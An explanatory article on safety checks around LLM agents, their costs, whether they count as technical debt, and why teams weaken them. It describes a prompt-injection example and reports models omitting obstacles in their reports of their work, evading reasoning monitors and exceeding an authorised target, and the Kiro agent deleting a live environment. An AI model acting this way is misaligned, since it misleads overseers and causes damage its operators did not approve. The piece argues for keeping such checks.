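# Safety checks around LLM agents: why software teams treat them as technical debt, and how to justify their cost

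## Agents and the checks placed around them

Software teams use "AI agent" to mean a system in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions over several steps by calling tools. A tool is any function that the surrounding software makes available to the model, such as searching a database, running a command, changing a customer's record or sending a message. Because a wrong action can lose money or destroy data, teams place checks around their agents. A check, often called a "guardrail", is any mechanism outside the model that tests, limits, approves or records what the agent does. Checks take effort to build and slow the agent down, and some teams come to treat them as technical debt, a term for shortcuts that create extra work later.

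The word "agent" has no settled definition, as IMDA, Singapore's media and technology regulator, acknowledges in its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). It usually refers to a system that plans and acts somewhat independently, over multiple steps, towards a goal set by a user. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* excludes programs that use a language model without letting it direct the work, such as simple chatbots.

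An online shop might let an agent handle refunds. When a customer writes that a $60 kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the message, looks up the order, compares the case with the shop's policy, and pays or refuses the refund. A chatbot that only explained the policy could give the customer wrong information, but the agent could also pay a refund that the policy doesn't allow.

### How the loop works

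A language model on its own takes in text, produces text and stops. The software around it, called the harness, runs the model in a loop, supplies the tools and context, and enforces limits. *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), a research paper, gives a longer list of what the harness controls, including where state is stored, when validation runs and when the agent stops. Usage of the term varies. Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) notes that some people use "harness" only for the part that drives the loop and call the prompts and tool descriptions "scaffolding", while others use it for everything except the model. The broad sense is more useful for discussing checks, since a check can sit in any of that software.

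For the broken kettle, the loop that the AI company Anthropic sets out in Anthropic's *How tool use works* would run like this:

1. The harness sends the model the customer's message, the shop's instructions and a list of tools. Each tool comes with a schema, a description of the fields that a request must contain.
2. The model replies with a tool call, a structured request to act. Here it asks for the order lookup and supplies the order number.
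3. The harness runs the database query in ordinary code and adds the result to the conversation.
4. The model, with the order now in view, emits a second tool call: refund this order, $60, reason "damaged".
5. The harness makes the payment and returns a confirmation. The loop ends when the model answers without asking for a tool, or when the harness hits a limit and stops it.

The model does not make the payment itself, so between steps 4 and 5 the refund exists only as data in the harness, where ordinary code can inspect, change, hold or discard it. Checks on actions depend on this interval. But for some tools, such as web search, Anthropic runs the loop on its own servers, and the developer's program usually receives the call only after it has run.

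*What makes a harness a harness* (de Macedo, 2026) defines a harness by four conditions: a loop, an interface to tools, active management of the model's context, and at least one control that does not depend on the model obeying instructions. It classifies a system without such a control as a demo. The definition is useful for countering the idea that checks are optional additions to a finished product, but it does little to justify any particular check, since a spending cap alone would satisfy the last condition.

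### Where each check sits

The message about the kettle could also contain a line telling the agent to ignore its instructions and refund $1,000 to the sender's account. OpenAI's guide uses a nearly identical attack as its example.

Input screening happens before the main model receives the message. In OpenAI's design, simple rules limit the message's length and search for forbidden phrases, while smaller models check whether the request is safe and on topic. If the message fails the screening, the customer gets a stock reply and the refund agent doesn't start.

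If the message gets through and the model makes a tool call for the $1,000, the harness can run a schema check to confirm that the call has an order number, a positive number as the amount, and no unexpected fields. IMDA recommends strict input formats of this kind for tools. A schema check catches malformed requests but passes well-formed ones for the wrong amount, including this request for $1,000.

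A permission rule allows or forbids an action based on who requests it and what the request contains. *Understanding Cedar policies* gives an example for a refund tool, written in Cedar, the rule language from Amazon's cloud division, AWS. The example lets one named user process refunds, but only below $500. The system denies anything that no rule permits, and a rule that forbids an action overrides any rule that allows it. AWS evaluates these rules at a gateway outside the agent's own code, so rewriting the agent does not loosen them. The $500 limit would block the $1,000 refund, but it would not block a $400 refund for a $60 kettle. To block that, the shop would also need a rule comparing the refund with the price paid.

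Schema checks and permission rules are deterministic checks, which apply a fixed rule and give the same answer every time. A fixed rule can't settle some questions, such as whether a customer's story supports the stated reason, or whether a complaint is the same one the shop settled last week, in different words. For these, a classifier check uses a model to judge whether the proposed action is acceptable. Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has a mode in which a classifier reviews most actions in the background and blocks the risky ones, according to Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*. The manual mode asks the user instead.

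An approval step makes the agent wait for a person's decision. The shop might require approval for every refund above $200. *Guardrails and human review* describes how this works in OpenAI's developer toolkit. The harness records an interruption instead of running the tool and returns the saved state of the run. Once a person approves or rejects the action, the run resumes from the same point, even if hours have passed. The guide lists large refunds, cancelled orders and payments among the actions that should go to a person until there is more confidence in the agent. Teams can choose how often the agent must ask, and IMDA's framework describes arrangements ranging from a person approving every action to a person only auditing afterwards.

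A sandbox confines an action to a restricted environment, such as a container or a bounded workspace, to keep its effects away from the host machine. *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps* (Dai, Openja and colleagues, 2026) defines the practice in roughly these terms. Unlike the other checks, a sandbox does not assess whether the action should go ahead. If the refund agent writes a short program to work out a partial refund, the harness can run it in a container with no network connection and no payment credentials. If the code is faulty, the worst result is a wrong amount. The payment itself has to happen outside the sandbox because it must reach an external system.

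The last check is monitoring. The harness logs every message, tool call and result, and a person or a program reviews the log later. This can reveal patterns that no check on a single call would detect, such as twelve refunds to the same card in one week, each under the limit.

What a check covers depends on where it is placed. In OpenAI's toolkit, input screening runs only for the first agent in a chain, and output screening only for the agent that writes the final answer. A company that has one agent sort incoming messages and another pay refunds could screen the incoming message and the final reply but leave the refund itself unchecked. OpenAI advises putting validation next to the tool that has the side effect.

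### Instructions are not checks, and records do not block

The shop could also write "never refund more than $500" into the prompt, the standing instructions that the model reads. This resembles the permission rule and takes almost no effort, but it only influences the model. Anthropic explains in its documentation of Claude Code's permissions that the harness enforces permission rules, whereas instructions shape what the model tries to do but don't change what the harness allows. A model can misread or lose track of an instruction, and a hostile message can persuade it to disregard one, which is why IMDA prefers to enforce human approval through system-level controls where possible.

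Prompt instructions are still useful. If the prompt states the limit, the model will rarely request more, and the rule will block fewer requests. Problems start when teams rely on the prompt to enforce every constraint. Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu (2026), in *Governing Technical Debt in Agentic AI Systems*, describe teams that add one line after another, such as "do not promise refunds", until nobody can safely edit the prompt. They suggest moving some of those constraints into deterministic checks. Each check has to cover the specific action the team wants to prevent. A permission rule on the payment tool stops the payment, but the agent can still promise the customer a refund. To catch that promise, the shop must examine the agent's outgoing message.

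Blocking an action is also different from recording it. A permission rule prevents the $1,000 refund, while a log lets the shop discover it the next morning. How useful that discovery is depends on whether anyone can still reverse the payment. An action is irreversible if nobody can undo its effects without too much expense or effort. Anthropic makes this distinction for Claude Code. The harness takes a snapshot of each file before an edit so that a user can go back, but it can't undo changes to remote databases or live deployments this way. The shop can probably recover a duplicate refund to a regular customer, but probably not money sent to a fraudster's account. Recording may be enough for the first kind of mistake, but the second needs a check that runs before the payment is made.

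### Misses and false alarms

A check that blocks can go wrong in two ways. It can let a harmful action through, which is a miss, or it can stop a harmless one, which is a false alarm. Two rates describe its performance:

$$\text{detection rate} = \frac{\text{harmful actions stopped}}{\text{all harmful actions}}, \qquad \text{false alarm rate} = \frac{\text{harmless actions stopped or flagged}}{\text{all harmless actions}}$$

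The share of misses is one minus the detection rate. The detection rate is measured over harmful actions and the false alarm rate over harmless ones, so a check can catch most harmful actions even though most of what it stops is harmless. Suppose an agent proposes 10,000 refunds a month, of which 50 are harmful, and a classifier check has a detection rate of 90% and a false alarm rate of 2%. It stops 45 of the 50 harmful refunds and 199 of the 9,950 good ones. Fewer than one in five of the 244 stopped refunds are harmful, so whoever reviews them will spend most of the time approving legitimate refunds.

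A classifier usually produces a score, and the team chooses the score at which it blocks a refund. A stricter threshold blocks more harmful refunds but also more harmless ones. To block more of the harmful refunds and fewer of the harmless ones, the team needs a better classifier or better information for it to work from.

Deterministic checks make the same two errors, but consistently. In AWS's refund example, the stated requirement is a limit of "$500 or less", but the rule as written admits only amounts below 500, so it would refuse every legitimate refund of exactly $500. Fixed rules can also miss commands they are meant to block. Anthropic warns that a rule in Claude Code against commands beginning "git push", which sends code to a shared repository, does not match the same command written with an extra option in the middle. Fixed rules can be wrong, but their errors are easier to find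 and repair because the rules are predictable.

### What a check costs, and who pays

For the refund agent, the costs of checking fall under six heads:

- Building. Someone has to write the schema, agree the limits with the finance department, and collect examples on which to test the classifier.
- Maintenance. The shop adds a currency, changes its returns policy or moves to a new model, and someone must revise the checks and test them again.
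- Computing. A classifier check means at least one more model call for each refund it examines. A schema check costs next to nothing to run.
- Delay. A blocking check adds its running time to every refund, good or bad. OpenAI's toolkit can run input screening in parallel with the agent, which saves the wait at the risk of wasted work, and on a payment the alarm could come after the money has left.
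- Interrupted work. After a false alarm the agent may retry or give up, and the customer writes in again.
- Human time. People approve refunds, read logs and sort real alarms from false ones.

Hydari and colleagues propose adding up each workflow's recurring costs, including retries and handing cases to people, and dividing by the number of completed transactions. They call the result the stochastic tax, the running cost of keeping an agent's variable behaviour within acceptable limits. The sum excludes the one-off expense of building a check.

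The engineering team usually has to fit building and maintaining the checks into its own schedule, support staff have to give them attention, and honest customers have to wait. Most of the benefit goes to the finance department, which avoids losses, and to customers whose accounts and data the agent would otherwise have damaged.

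## What technical debt means, and when a safety check counts as debt

Some of the engineers who maintain these checks list them as technical debt, alongside old libraries and unfinished rewrites. The label matters because teams try to eliminate technical debt. If the shop's $500 refund limit is debt, the sensible long-term plan is to remove it.

### Where the term comes from

The idea of technical debt comes from Ward Cunningham's *The WyCash Portfolio Management System* (1992), a short report on a program for managing short-term securities. His team grew the program from a prototype and rewrote its mature parts many times. The report compares shipping first-time code to borrowing money. The team delivers sooner, and the debt does no harm if they rewrite the code promptly. Until they do, the time programmers spend on code that isn't quite right counts as interest, and enough unpaid debt can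 bring a whole engineering organisation to a standstill.

Cunningham accepted borrowing. The usual alternative, working out a whole program in detail before writing any of it, was like buying without a loan. In a later talk, transcribed in C2 Wiki's *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham described the debt as a mismatch between the program and what its programmers had since learned about their subject. They keep running into this mismatch, which slows them down.

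On this account, a rewrite repays the debt's principal, and the interest then stops. A cost that continues even after the best possible rewrite is more like rent than interest.

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google (2015) applied the term to machine learning. They argued that machine learning offers quick wins, but that real systems commonly incur massive maintenance costs. Much of the trouble they describe lies outside the code. A model depends on data that can change, its outputs can influence the data it later learns from, and other systems can come to rely on those outputs without the model's owners knowing. They also warned of correction cascades, in which a team keeps adding models to fix the errors of earlier ones, until nobody can improve the original without disrupting the rest.

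This stretched Cunningham's original meaning of debt, a loan that a team took out knowingly. A machine-learning team can take on debt without deciding to. One of the risk factors that Sculley and colleagues list is change in the outside world, which continues however carefully the team works. Once "debt" includes problems like that, it is easy to apply the word to anything that needs upkeep.

### Debt and tax in agent systems

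Hydari and colleagues applied the term to agents and separated two things it had come to cover, agentic technical debt and stochastic tax. Agentic technical debt is the stock of liability that builds up when a team patches together prompts, memory, tool schemas, control policies and monitoring faster than it can validate, standardise and govern them. Stochastic tax, as before, is a flow, the running cost of keeping the agent within acceptable limits.

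They name five mechanisms by which the debt accumulates. For the refund agent, these would look as follows:

- Autonomy. The agent chooses its tools and the order of its steps, so what it does can drift away from what the shop intended.
- Semantic ambiguity. The instructions are in ordinary language, and changing "may refund" to "should refund" can change how the agent behaves.
- Stochasticity. The same complaint can lead to different tool calls on two different runs.
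- Persistent state. The agent's memory may still hold a returns policy that the shop has replaced.
- Latency amplification. A poor model call wastes seconds and can set off retries, which make the slowest refunds slower still.

Most of these are properties of any agent, however well built. They produce debt when a team responds to them with patches. One result is an overgrown prompt, which Hydari and colleagues call a prompt cascade, after correction cascades in machine learning.

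Hydari and colleagues give another example, an insurance workflow that one of them observed. Separate agents for car, home and life policies ran one after another. The design was logically sound, but each agent added delay, each handoff added a place where the process could fail, and a change to one step could force the team to revalidate the whole chain. Another prompt or wrapper would not have helped much. They suggest redesigning such a workflow to run the agents in parallel.

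Debt can also grow while the team changes nothing. When a supplier updates its model, a prompt that worked reliably last month may behave differently, and the team has to find out where.

Unlike debt, the tax doesn't depend on anyone's mistake. *Modeling Agentic Technical Debt and Stochastic Tax* (Hydari, Iqbal and Ramasubbu, 2026) gives the example of three people who put the same question to a well-built assistant. All three get equivalent answers, but the runs differ in how many steps, tool calls and retries they take, and so in what they cost, and this variation is the tax. If one of the three had set up a project with conflicting instructions and undocumented connections to other systems, some of the trouble would come from debt, and tidying up the project would remove that part.

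They chose "tax" over "interest" because interest ends when the borrower repays. Their worked example is an invented agent that handles 10,000 supplier payments a month. Its stochastic tax is $0.69 per payment with no technical debt and $1.34 with the maximum. These figures illustrate the distinction but can't confirm it, because the inputs are made up and the model is built so that the cost never falls to zero. They also assume that maximum debt multiplies the cost of retries by 3.5 but the cost of security and guardrails by only 1.3. If that is even roughly right, paying off the debt would leave most of the cost of security and guardrails in place.

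### The case for calling checks debt

The argument that checks are debt has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Every check is code that somebody has to maintain.
2. A check makes up for a weakness in the model.
3. Models keep improving.
4. So today's checks will soon be dead weight, and a team should invest little in them.

Its best support comes from Anthropic, which has seen parts of its own harnesses go stale. *Agent Harness Design* (2026) says that harnesses encode assumptions about what the model can't do on its own, and that those assumptions go out of date. It advises developers to retest them whenever models become more capable and to keep asking what they can stop doing. The article counts guardrails as part of the harness, and its closing advice to prune covers "boundaries" as well as structure, so a reader could easily apply it to every check in the system.

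The standard example is "context anxiety", Claude Sonnet 4.5's tendency to wrap up long tasks early as it approached what it treated as the limit of the text it could hold. Anthropic's engineers added resets, which cleared the history and started a fresh agent from a handoff note. The behaviour disappeared with Claude Opus 4.5, so the resets were no longer needed.

The reasoning comes from an engineering post that Anthropic published in March 2026, which gives more of the evidence. An engineer there built a harness with three agents: a planner that turned a one-line request into a specification, a generator that wrote the application feature by feature in "sprints", and an evaluator that clicked through the running program as a user would and failed any sprint that fell below a set standard. Building a tool for making retro video games cost over twenty times as much with this harness as with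 a single agent. But the engineer could play the game the harness produced, while the single agent's game did not respond to the controls.

After Opus 4.6 came out, the engineer dropped the sprints and ran the evaluator only at the end of the build. The evaluator had become unnecessary overhead on tasks that the new model handled reliably alone, but it still helped on harder ones. In a music-production program, for instance, it found that the record button switched on and off without capturing any sound.

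So one model upgrade made an expensive component redundant for some tasks but left it useful for others. This is evidence for the argument, at least for components of this kind.

### Upkeep is not enough to make something debt

Safety checks need maintenance, and Hydari and colleagues warn managers against budgeting for guardrails as a one-time build. But the need for maintenance alone is no more a reason to remove a check than it is to retire the payment tool, which also needs maintenance.

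In Cunningham's sense, interest is the extra effort caused by code that isn't quite right. If the shop keeps its refund limit in one place, has tests for it and knows who may change it, raising the limit from $500 to $600 takes a few minutes. If the number appears in two prompts, a payment rule and a spreadsheet formula, the same change takes an afternoon, and someone will probably miss a copy. The extra time is interest, and the team can eliminate it while keeping the limit.

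### Skill and authority

Some checks do make up for the model's lack of skill. The resets, sprints and evaluator helped a model finish work it would otherwise have done badly, and they lost value as the model got better. A refund agent might have a similar check, such as a step that makes it restate the returns policy before deciding each case.

Other checks limit the agent's authority or contain the damage it can do. The refund limit caps how much of the shop's money the agent may commit without asking. A sandbox keeps a faulty program away from the host machine. To tell whether a check makes up for a lack of skill or limits authority, the shop can ask if it would want the same check on an excellent human employee. It wouldn't make an experienced clerk recite the returns policy, but it would still set a spending limit. The limit protects the shop when a fraudster fools the clerk, when somebody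 steals the clerk's password, or when the clerk hasn't heard that the policy changed yesterday. An agent faces similar risks from hostile messages, leaked credentials and stale instructions, and a better model can resist only some of these.

Anthropic's own advice allows for this. *Agent Harness Design* points out that the model doesn't necessarily know where an application's security boundary lies. It suggests asking the user to confirm actions that are hard to reverse, and creating dedicated tools for actions that need a boundary. A general command-line tool gives the harness only a string of text, whereas a dedicated refund tool gives it named fields that it can inspect, hold or log. The article also recommends that file-editing tools refuse an edit if the file has changed since the agent last read it. That check would be just as useful to a perfect programmer, who also wouldn't know that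 a colleague had just changed the file.

Anthropic wants developers to keep reviewing these boundaries. The classifier that reviews Claude Code's actions can reduce the need for dedicated tools, although Anthropic would use it only where users trust the general direction of the task. In this case, a better model changes how the harness enforces the boundary, but the user still needs a boundary.

A more skilled agent also needs limits somewhat less, because it proposes fewer wrong refunds for a limit to stop. But the need depends on how many wrong actions get through and how much damage each can do, and companies tend to give a better agent more to do. Suppose the old model gets one refund in 500 wrong and handles 1,000 a month, which makes two wrong refunds. The new model gets only one in 2,000 wrong, so the shop gives it all 10,000, which makes five. The shop may also let it cancel orders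 and change delivery addresses. A better model can be a good reason to raise a limit from $500 to $800, but it is a poor reason to have no limit.

### Better models are not always better behaved

Models do become more skilled. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional work, and by 9 percentage points on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific work done through a command line. On both tests, the new model cost less than a third as much to run as its predecessor.

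Alignment tests examine whether a model behaves as its developers and users intend. The two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most of these tests, according to the system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with each model. Zvi Mowshowitz quotes it at length in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI reports that the new models took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks but were more likely to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. Clubic's *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* gives the example of a missing file that the model was supposed to edit. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, made omissions in the models' descriptions less common.

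Other results in the system card also matter to anyone planning to remove a check. OpenAI found that the new models had become worse at resisting jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, so it adjusted their refusals. GPT-6.2 Astra also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

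The omissions are probably the most relevant to the shop. If an upgraded agent can't find an order but writes a fluent summary reporting the case as closed, the upgrade has improved its writing without making it more honest. A check that compares the summary with the payment log is therefore as useful as it was before the upgrade.

Mowshowitz interprets the flat scores as a sign of falling behind, because he thinks tests become more misleading over time while the challenge grows. Equal scores alone can't establish that. But if models are getting better at detecting when they are being tested, a good score is weaker evidence of how they behave in actual use.

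Behaviour did improve in the release before this one. Across more than 54,000 simulated Codex tasks, OpenAI found about half as many of the more serious problems with GPT-6 Astra as with the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* also reports that, in a test without the company's production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases and GPT-6 Astra in none. Behaviour can improve a great deal between models, but a team can't assume that it will improve whenever skill does.

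OpenAI did not treat the improvement as a reason to check less. It added monitoring to all outside use of GPT-6 Astra that involves tools, at a significant cost in computing. OpenAI also noted in September 2026 that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. Simple statistics support the caution. If a test of $n$ independent cases finds no failures, the true failure rate could still, at 95% confidence, be as high as roughly

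$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Finding no failures in 300 test cases is therefore compatible with a failure rate of 1%, or 100 of the shop's 10,000 monthly refunds. This assumes that the test cases resemble real requests, and hostile customers will try to send requests that don't resemble them.

### What removing a component can reveal

Even a check that makes up for weak skill can be worth improving while it is needed. The game in Anthropic's experiment was broken without the evaluator and worked with it, but early versions of the evaluator were unreliable. They found genuine faults, rated them as minor, and approved the application anyway. The engineer had to read the evaluator's logs and correct its instructions several times before its grades were reasonable. A team that skipped this work because it expected the evaluator to be obsolete soon would have been left with a check that approved broken software.

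In the same experiment, the engineer first cut the harness back radically, failed to match the original's results, and could no longer tell which parts had mattered. Removing one component at a time and comparing the results worked better.

That method works when removing a needed component causes visible problems quickly. If the sprints had still been necessary, the application would have come out worse within a run or two. But a shop that removes the confirmation step for deleting customer records may see hundreds of runs that look the same as before, until one of them deletes the records. Those earlier runs provide very little evidence about a rare and severe failure, just as a clean test on 300 cases does, so a trial removal isn't enough to justify retiring this kind of check.

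### Four hard examples

A safety check's debt is the extra work that shortcuts have added to changing, testing or controlling it. Its running cost is what the team would still have to spend if it had built the check well. Many checks have some of both.

A **JSON repair loop** handles malformed tool calls, which models usually write in a text format called JSON. When a call has a missing bracket or a number where a date should be, the loop returns the error to the model and asks it to try again. The loop makes up for the model's lack of skill, and the retries are part of the stochastic tax. If the new model stops producing malformed calls, the shop can remove the loop. But the shop's own tool schemas may be causing the errors. Hydari and colleagues link malformed calls and retries to fragile schemas, and a loop that repairs 8% of all calls may be masking a schema with two fields called "date".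 In that case the schema is the debt, and the shop keeps running retries to work around it. Either way, the validation that detects malformed calls should stay, because the payment system needs an order number no matter who sends the request.

**A deletion confirmation** takes people's attention each time it appears, but that ongoing burden isn't technical debt. A more skilled model wouldn't remove the need for it, because the shop still has to decide whether it wants those records gone. A better way to undo the deletion, such as a 30-day holding area with a separate backup, can make the confirmation unnecessary. A confirmation can still carry debt if the team built it in a hurry. For example, one that searches command text for the word "delete" will interrupt harmless work and miss commands that destroy data under another name. The team can fix this by building a dedicated deletion tool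 with the confirmation attached to it.

**A long list of prompt prohibitions** is almost pure debt. The lines interfere with each other, nobody remembers why half of them are there, and every edit risks changing the agent's behaviour somewhere else. They also aren't checks in the strict sense. In *Agent Harness Engineering*, the software engineer Addy Osmani (2026) argues that each rule should trace back to a specific failure or a hard outside constraint, and cites a company that keeps its rule file under 60 lines. To remove the debt, the shop would move the prohibitions that matter into code, test the agent without the others, and delete those that make no difference. Maintaining a short list with a known reason for each line counts as ordinary upkeep.

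**An untested content filter.** Suppose the shop bought a classifier to screen the agent's outgoing messages for abuse and false promises, switched it on before a launch, and never measured its detection rate or false alarm rate. The shop has a good reason to screen those messages, and a well-tested filter would be a running cost rather than debt. The debt is the missing measurement. Without it, nobody can tell whether changing the threshold, replacing the filter or moving to a new model makes things better or worse. Anthropic's evaluator before its tuning is a fair example of how an untested judge can perform. The team can clear this debt by testing the filter on real messages. Deleting the filter would save money but remove the shop's only protection, unless tests had shown that it caught nothing worth catching.

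### When the missing check is the debt

Hydari and colleagues count missing traces, incomplete tests, insufficient monitoring and unclear ownership as agentic debt, so a missing check can be debt too. Suppose the shop launches its refund agent in time for the holidays without a limit on the payment tool, and plans to add one in January. This closely fits Cunningham's description, because the team delivers sooner by shipping something it knows is incomplete.

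The interest starts at once. Someone in finance looks through the refunds by hand each morning, and when a customer disputes a payment, an engineer reconstructs what happened from partial logs. The principal grows too. Adding a simple $500 limit would have taken a day in November, but by January two other agents use the same payment tool, and the limit would break one that issues supplier credits of several thousand dollars.

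A missing check is debt only when the action needs one and the team has put off adding it. If an agent only sorts support tickets into queues, leaving out an approval step isn't debt, because a wrong choice does little harm and is easy to reverse.

This also limits Osmani's rule of adding constraints only after a real failure. The rule keeps a harness lean and works well when failures do little damage, but when an action is irreversible, the first failure may be the one the check was supposed to prevent. His own recommendations allow for this, since they include scripts that block commands for wiping files or dropping database tables before the agent can run them.

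The debt metaphor works less well for rare, severe failures. Interest on a loan builds up regularly and visibly, but a missing limit on an irreversible action may cost nothing for a year and then cost more than the whole project was worth. That makes it more like going without insurance. Hydari and colleagues accept that average costs represent such failures poorly, and recommend tracking these risks separately. A team that lists the missing refund limit as technical debt should also record the largest loss that the gap allows.

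## Why teams postpone, weaken or skip checks

A team may agree that its payment tool needs a limit but postpone the work until next quarter, or add the limit and raise it whenever it gets in the way. Some teams do this out of carelessness, but researchers who studied factories and space flight found conscientious people doing much the same thing. Their explanations also apply to software agents, though some apply better than others.

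### Pressure for output

In the 1980s the success of Japanese firms led many American companies to take up quality programmes. By the mid-1990s the programmes had fallen out of fashion, even though they worked well for companies that committed to them. Repenning and Sterman (2001), in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*, tried to explain why. The two management researchers drew on more than a dozen case studies, in industries from oil to telecommunications, and described what they called the capability trap. Their starting point is simple:

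$$\text{output} = \text{hours spent working} \times \text{capability}$$

Capability is how much an hour of work yields. An hour of overtime adds to output once, while an hour spent removing the cause of defects makes every later hour more productive. But improvements take time to pay off, and capability wears away if nobody maintains it. For the online shop's refund agent, the trap would work like this:

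1. Output falls short of a target. Managers want the agent to handle exchanges as well as refunds by the holidays, and they press the engineers to go faster.
2. The engineers work longer hours until they have no more to give. Then they take time from prevention. They stop updating the examples on which they test the classifier check, and they stop reading the logs.
3. Output rises at once, because the old test examples and last month's fixes are still good enough. The exchange feature ships on time.
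4. Capability declines. The returns policy has changed and the classifier hasn't, so more bad refunds get through, and the engineers spend days tracing them.
5. Output falls short again. Managers press harder, and prevention gets even less time than before.

Repenning and Sterman call this pattern "better before worse". The delay between steps 3 and 4 also hides the cause, since people tend to look for causes close to the problem in time and place. In one of their examples, managers press each worker for the equivalent of six more productive hours a week. Workers find two by cutting breaks and four by dropping training and improvement. The managers see six hours' worth of extra output and attribute all of it to less slacking, which overstates the gain in effort by a factor of three. When output falls months later, the drop looks to them like more slacking.

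Promotions make the trap worse. Companies that depend on last-minute rescues promote the rescuers to senior posts, where they favour people like themselves. The paper's title comes from an engineer at a car company who had noticed this.

The best evidence comes from chemical plants. In 1991 Du Pont found that it spent 10–30% more on maintenance than the industry's leaders, relative to the value of its plants, yet its plants ran 10–15% less of the time. Plants that moved to planned maintenance by the end of 1993 cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs at 23 comparable plants rose by 7%. Plants were not randomly assigned to the programme, so keener managers may account for some of the difference. At a BP refinery in Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme before results improved, which is the temporary setback the theory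 predicts. One team there had known for eight years how to eliminate a wasteful gas flare, and under the programme it did so in two weeks for $5,000, saving $1.5 million a year.

The capability trap explains well why teams neglect the upkeep of checks, since stale test sets and unread logs gradually slow everybody down. It explains less well why teams leave out a limit on an irreversible action, because an agent without that limit can keep working quickly and well until it deletes the wrong records.

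### Shortcuts that went well

The space shuttle Challenger exploded 73 seconds after launch in 1986, killing all seven crew members. *Normalization of Deviance* (Wright, 2025) recounts that NASA officials had repeatedly approved flights despite a known problem with the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. The sociologist Diane Vaughan spent nine years studying the decision to launch. According to Security Boulevard's *What the Challenger Tragedy Can Teach CISOs and SOC Teams* (2020), she concluded the opposite of the usual account, in which callous managers worried about another delay overruled engineers who went by the book. The article applies the lesson to well-meaning security staff who are misled by their own assumptions.

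Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for a process in which people depart from a rule, nothing bad happens, and the departure becomes ordinary practice. The next departure starts from that new practice, so a team can move far from the original rule without anyone deciding to be reckless.

Johann Rehberger applied the idea to AI agents in a December 2025 essay, which Willison (2025) quotes at length in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI*. Rehberger argues that companies let unreliable model output trigger actions with real consequences. Because this usually goes well, he says, they relax or drop human oversight because "it worked last time" and mistake the absence of a successful attack for good security.

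A little arithmetic shows why the mistake is so easy to make. If the shop removes the confirmation step for deleting records, suppose that one deletion in 1,000 would then destroy something important. The chance that the next 200 deletions all pass without trouble is

$$0.999^{200} \approx 0.82$$

About four in five teams that took this shortcut would use it 200 times without a problem, just as they would if it were perfectly safe. Their record is even less informative about hostile messages, because an agent may have gone a year without a successful attack only because nobody tried one.

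Vaughan studied one organisation closely, and Rehberger argues by analogy, without measuring how often companies drop oversight or why. Other fields offer some support. Schneier (2016), in *IT Security and the Normalization of Deviance*, lists seven factors that John Banja identified in healthcare, and reports seeing the same ones "again and again" in large IT organisations. Two of them are the beliefs that the rules are stupid and inefficient and that they don't apply to oneself. The first belief can be partly right. In the earlier refund example, about four in five of the refunds that the classifier stopped were legitimate. Staff who spend their days releasing them have good reason to think the check is badly made, and can easily start ignoring it.

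### Targets, credit and interruptions

Companies often set targets for how much software their engineers ship, and now for how much they use AI. Amazon's retail division expected most teams to triple their release speed and at least 25 teams to increase their output tenfold, according to an internal document described in People Matters' *Amazon expands internal AI tools to 700+ teams as adoption accelerates*. The document cited Goodhart's law, the idea that making a measure into a target can distort behaviour.

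Some Amazon employees built KiroRank, a leaderboard of activity on Kiro, the company's coding agent. Others began giving agents pointless tasks to climb it, according to The Decoder's *Amazon kills internal AI leaderboard after employees gamed it with pointless tasks*. Amazon shut the leaderboard down in May 2026, and a spokesperson said it "was never intended to promote the use of AI for usage's sake", according to Mint's *Amazon tells staff to stop using AI just to use AI*. By October, Amazon had revised its guidance for engineers. The company now treats adoption and token use, the amount of text the models process, as useful signals but warns against making them targets, according to EconoTimes' *Amazon Reorients AI Metrics Around Customer and Business Outcomes* (2026).

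The KiroRank episode shows how quickly engineers respond to a number that somebody is watching. They padded a usage score, which is different from skipping a safety check, and no loss of safety was reported. A team that has to triple its releases must either review changes three times as fast or review each one less, while nobody at the shop has a target for preventing refund errors.

Prevention is hard to reward because its success is hard to see. In *When Successful Security Measures Are Taken For Granted*, Zeltser imagines executives who have had no recent breaches and wonder why they need a head of security. A year without incidents can result from a good check or from luck with a useless one.

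Approval requests are an obvious interruption, and they often affect the person who can turn them off. AWS told The Stack that Kiro asks for authorisation by default before taking any action, and that users configure which actions it can take. An engineer whom Kiro interrupts thirty times a day can therefore change the settings to reduce the interruptions. Even an engineer who leaves the requests on may develop approval fatigue and approve them without reading them. The customers or other teams who would bear the loss from a harmful action usually can't change the settings.

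### The Kiro interruption

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let the Kiro agent make changes to the system behind Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on AWS. The Financial Times reported the incident in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. According to Techzine's summary of that report, *AI tools AWS cause hours of disruption to cloud systems*, the agent decided that the best solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The interruption lasted 13 hours.

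Employees told the newspaper that AWS treated its AI tools as extensions of the people operating them and gave the tools the same permissions. The engineers didn't need the second person's approval that would normally be required. A senior employee counted at least two outages of this kind within a few months and called them "small but entirely foreseeable". Jacobs's *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages* reports that, according to three employees, an older coding assistant, Amazon Q Developer, had played a part in the earlier outage.

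Amazon was promoting these tools at the time. The company reportedly wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and tracked their progress. In a memo the month before the interruption, Amazon told engineers that it did not plan to support additional outside AI coding tools and steered them towards its own (Reuters, *Amazon pushes in-house AI coding tool Kiro over competitors', memo shows*, 2025).

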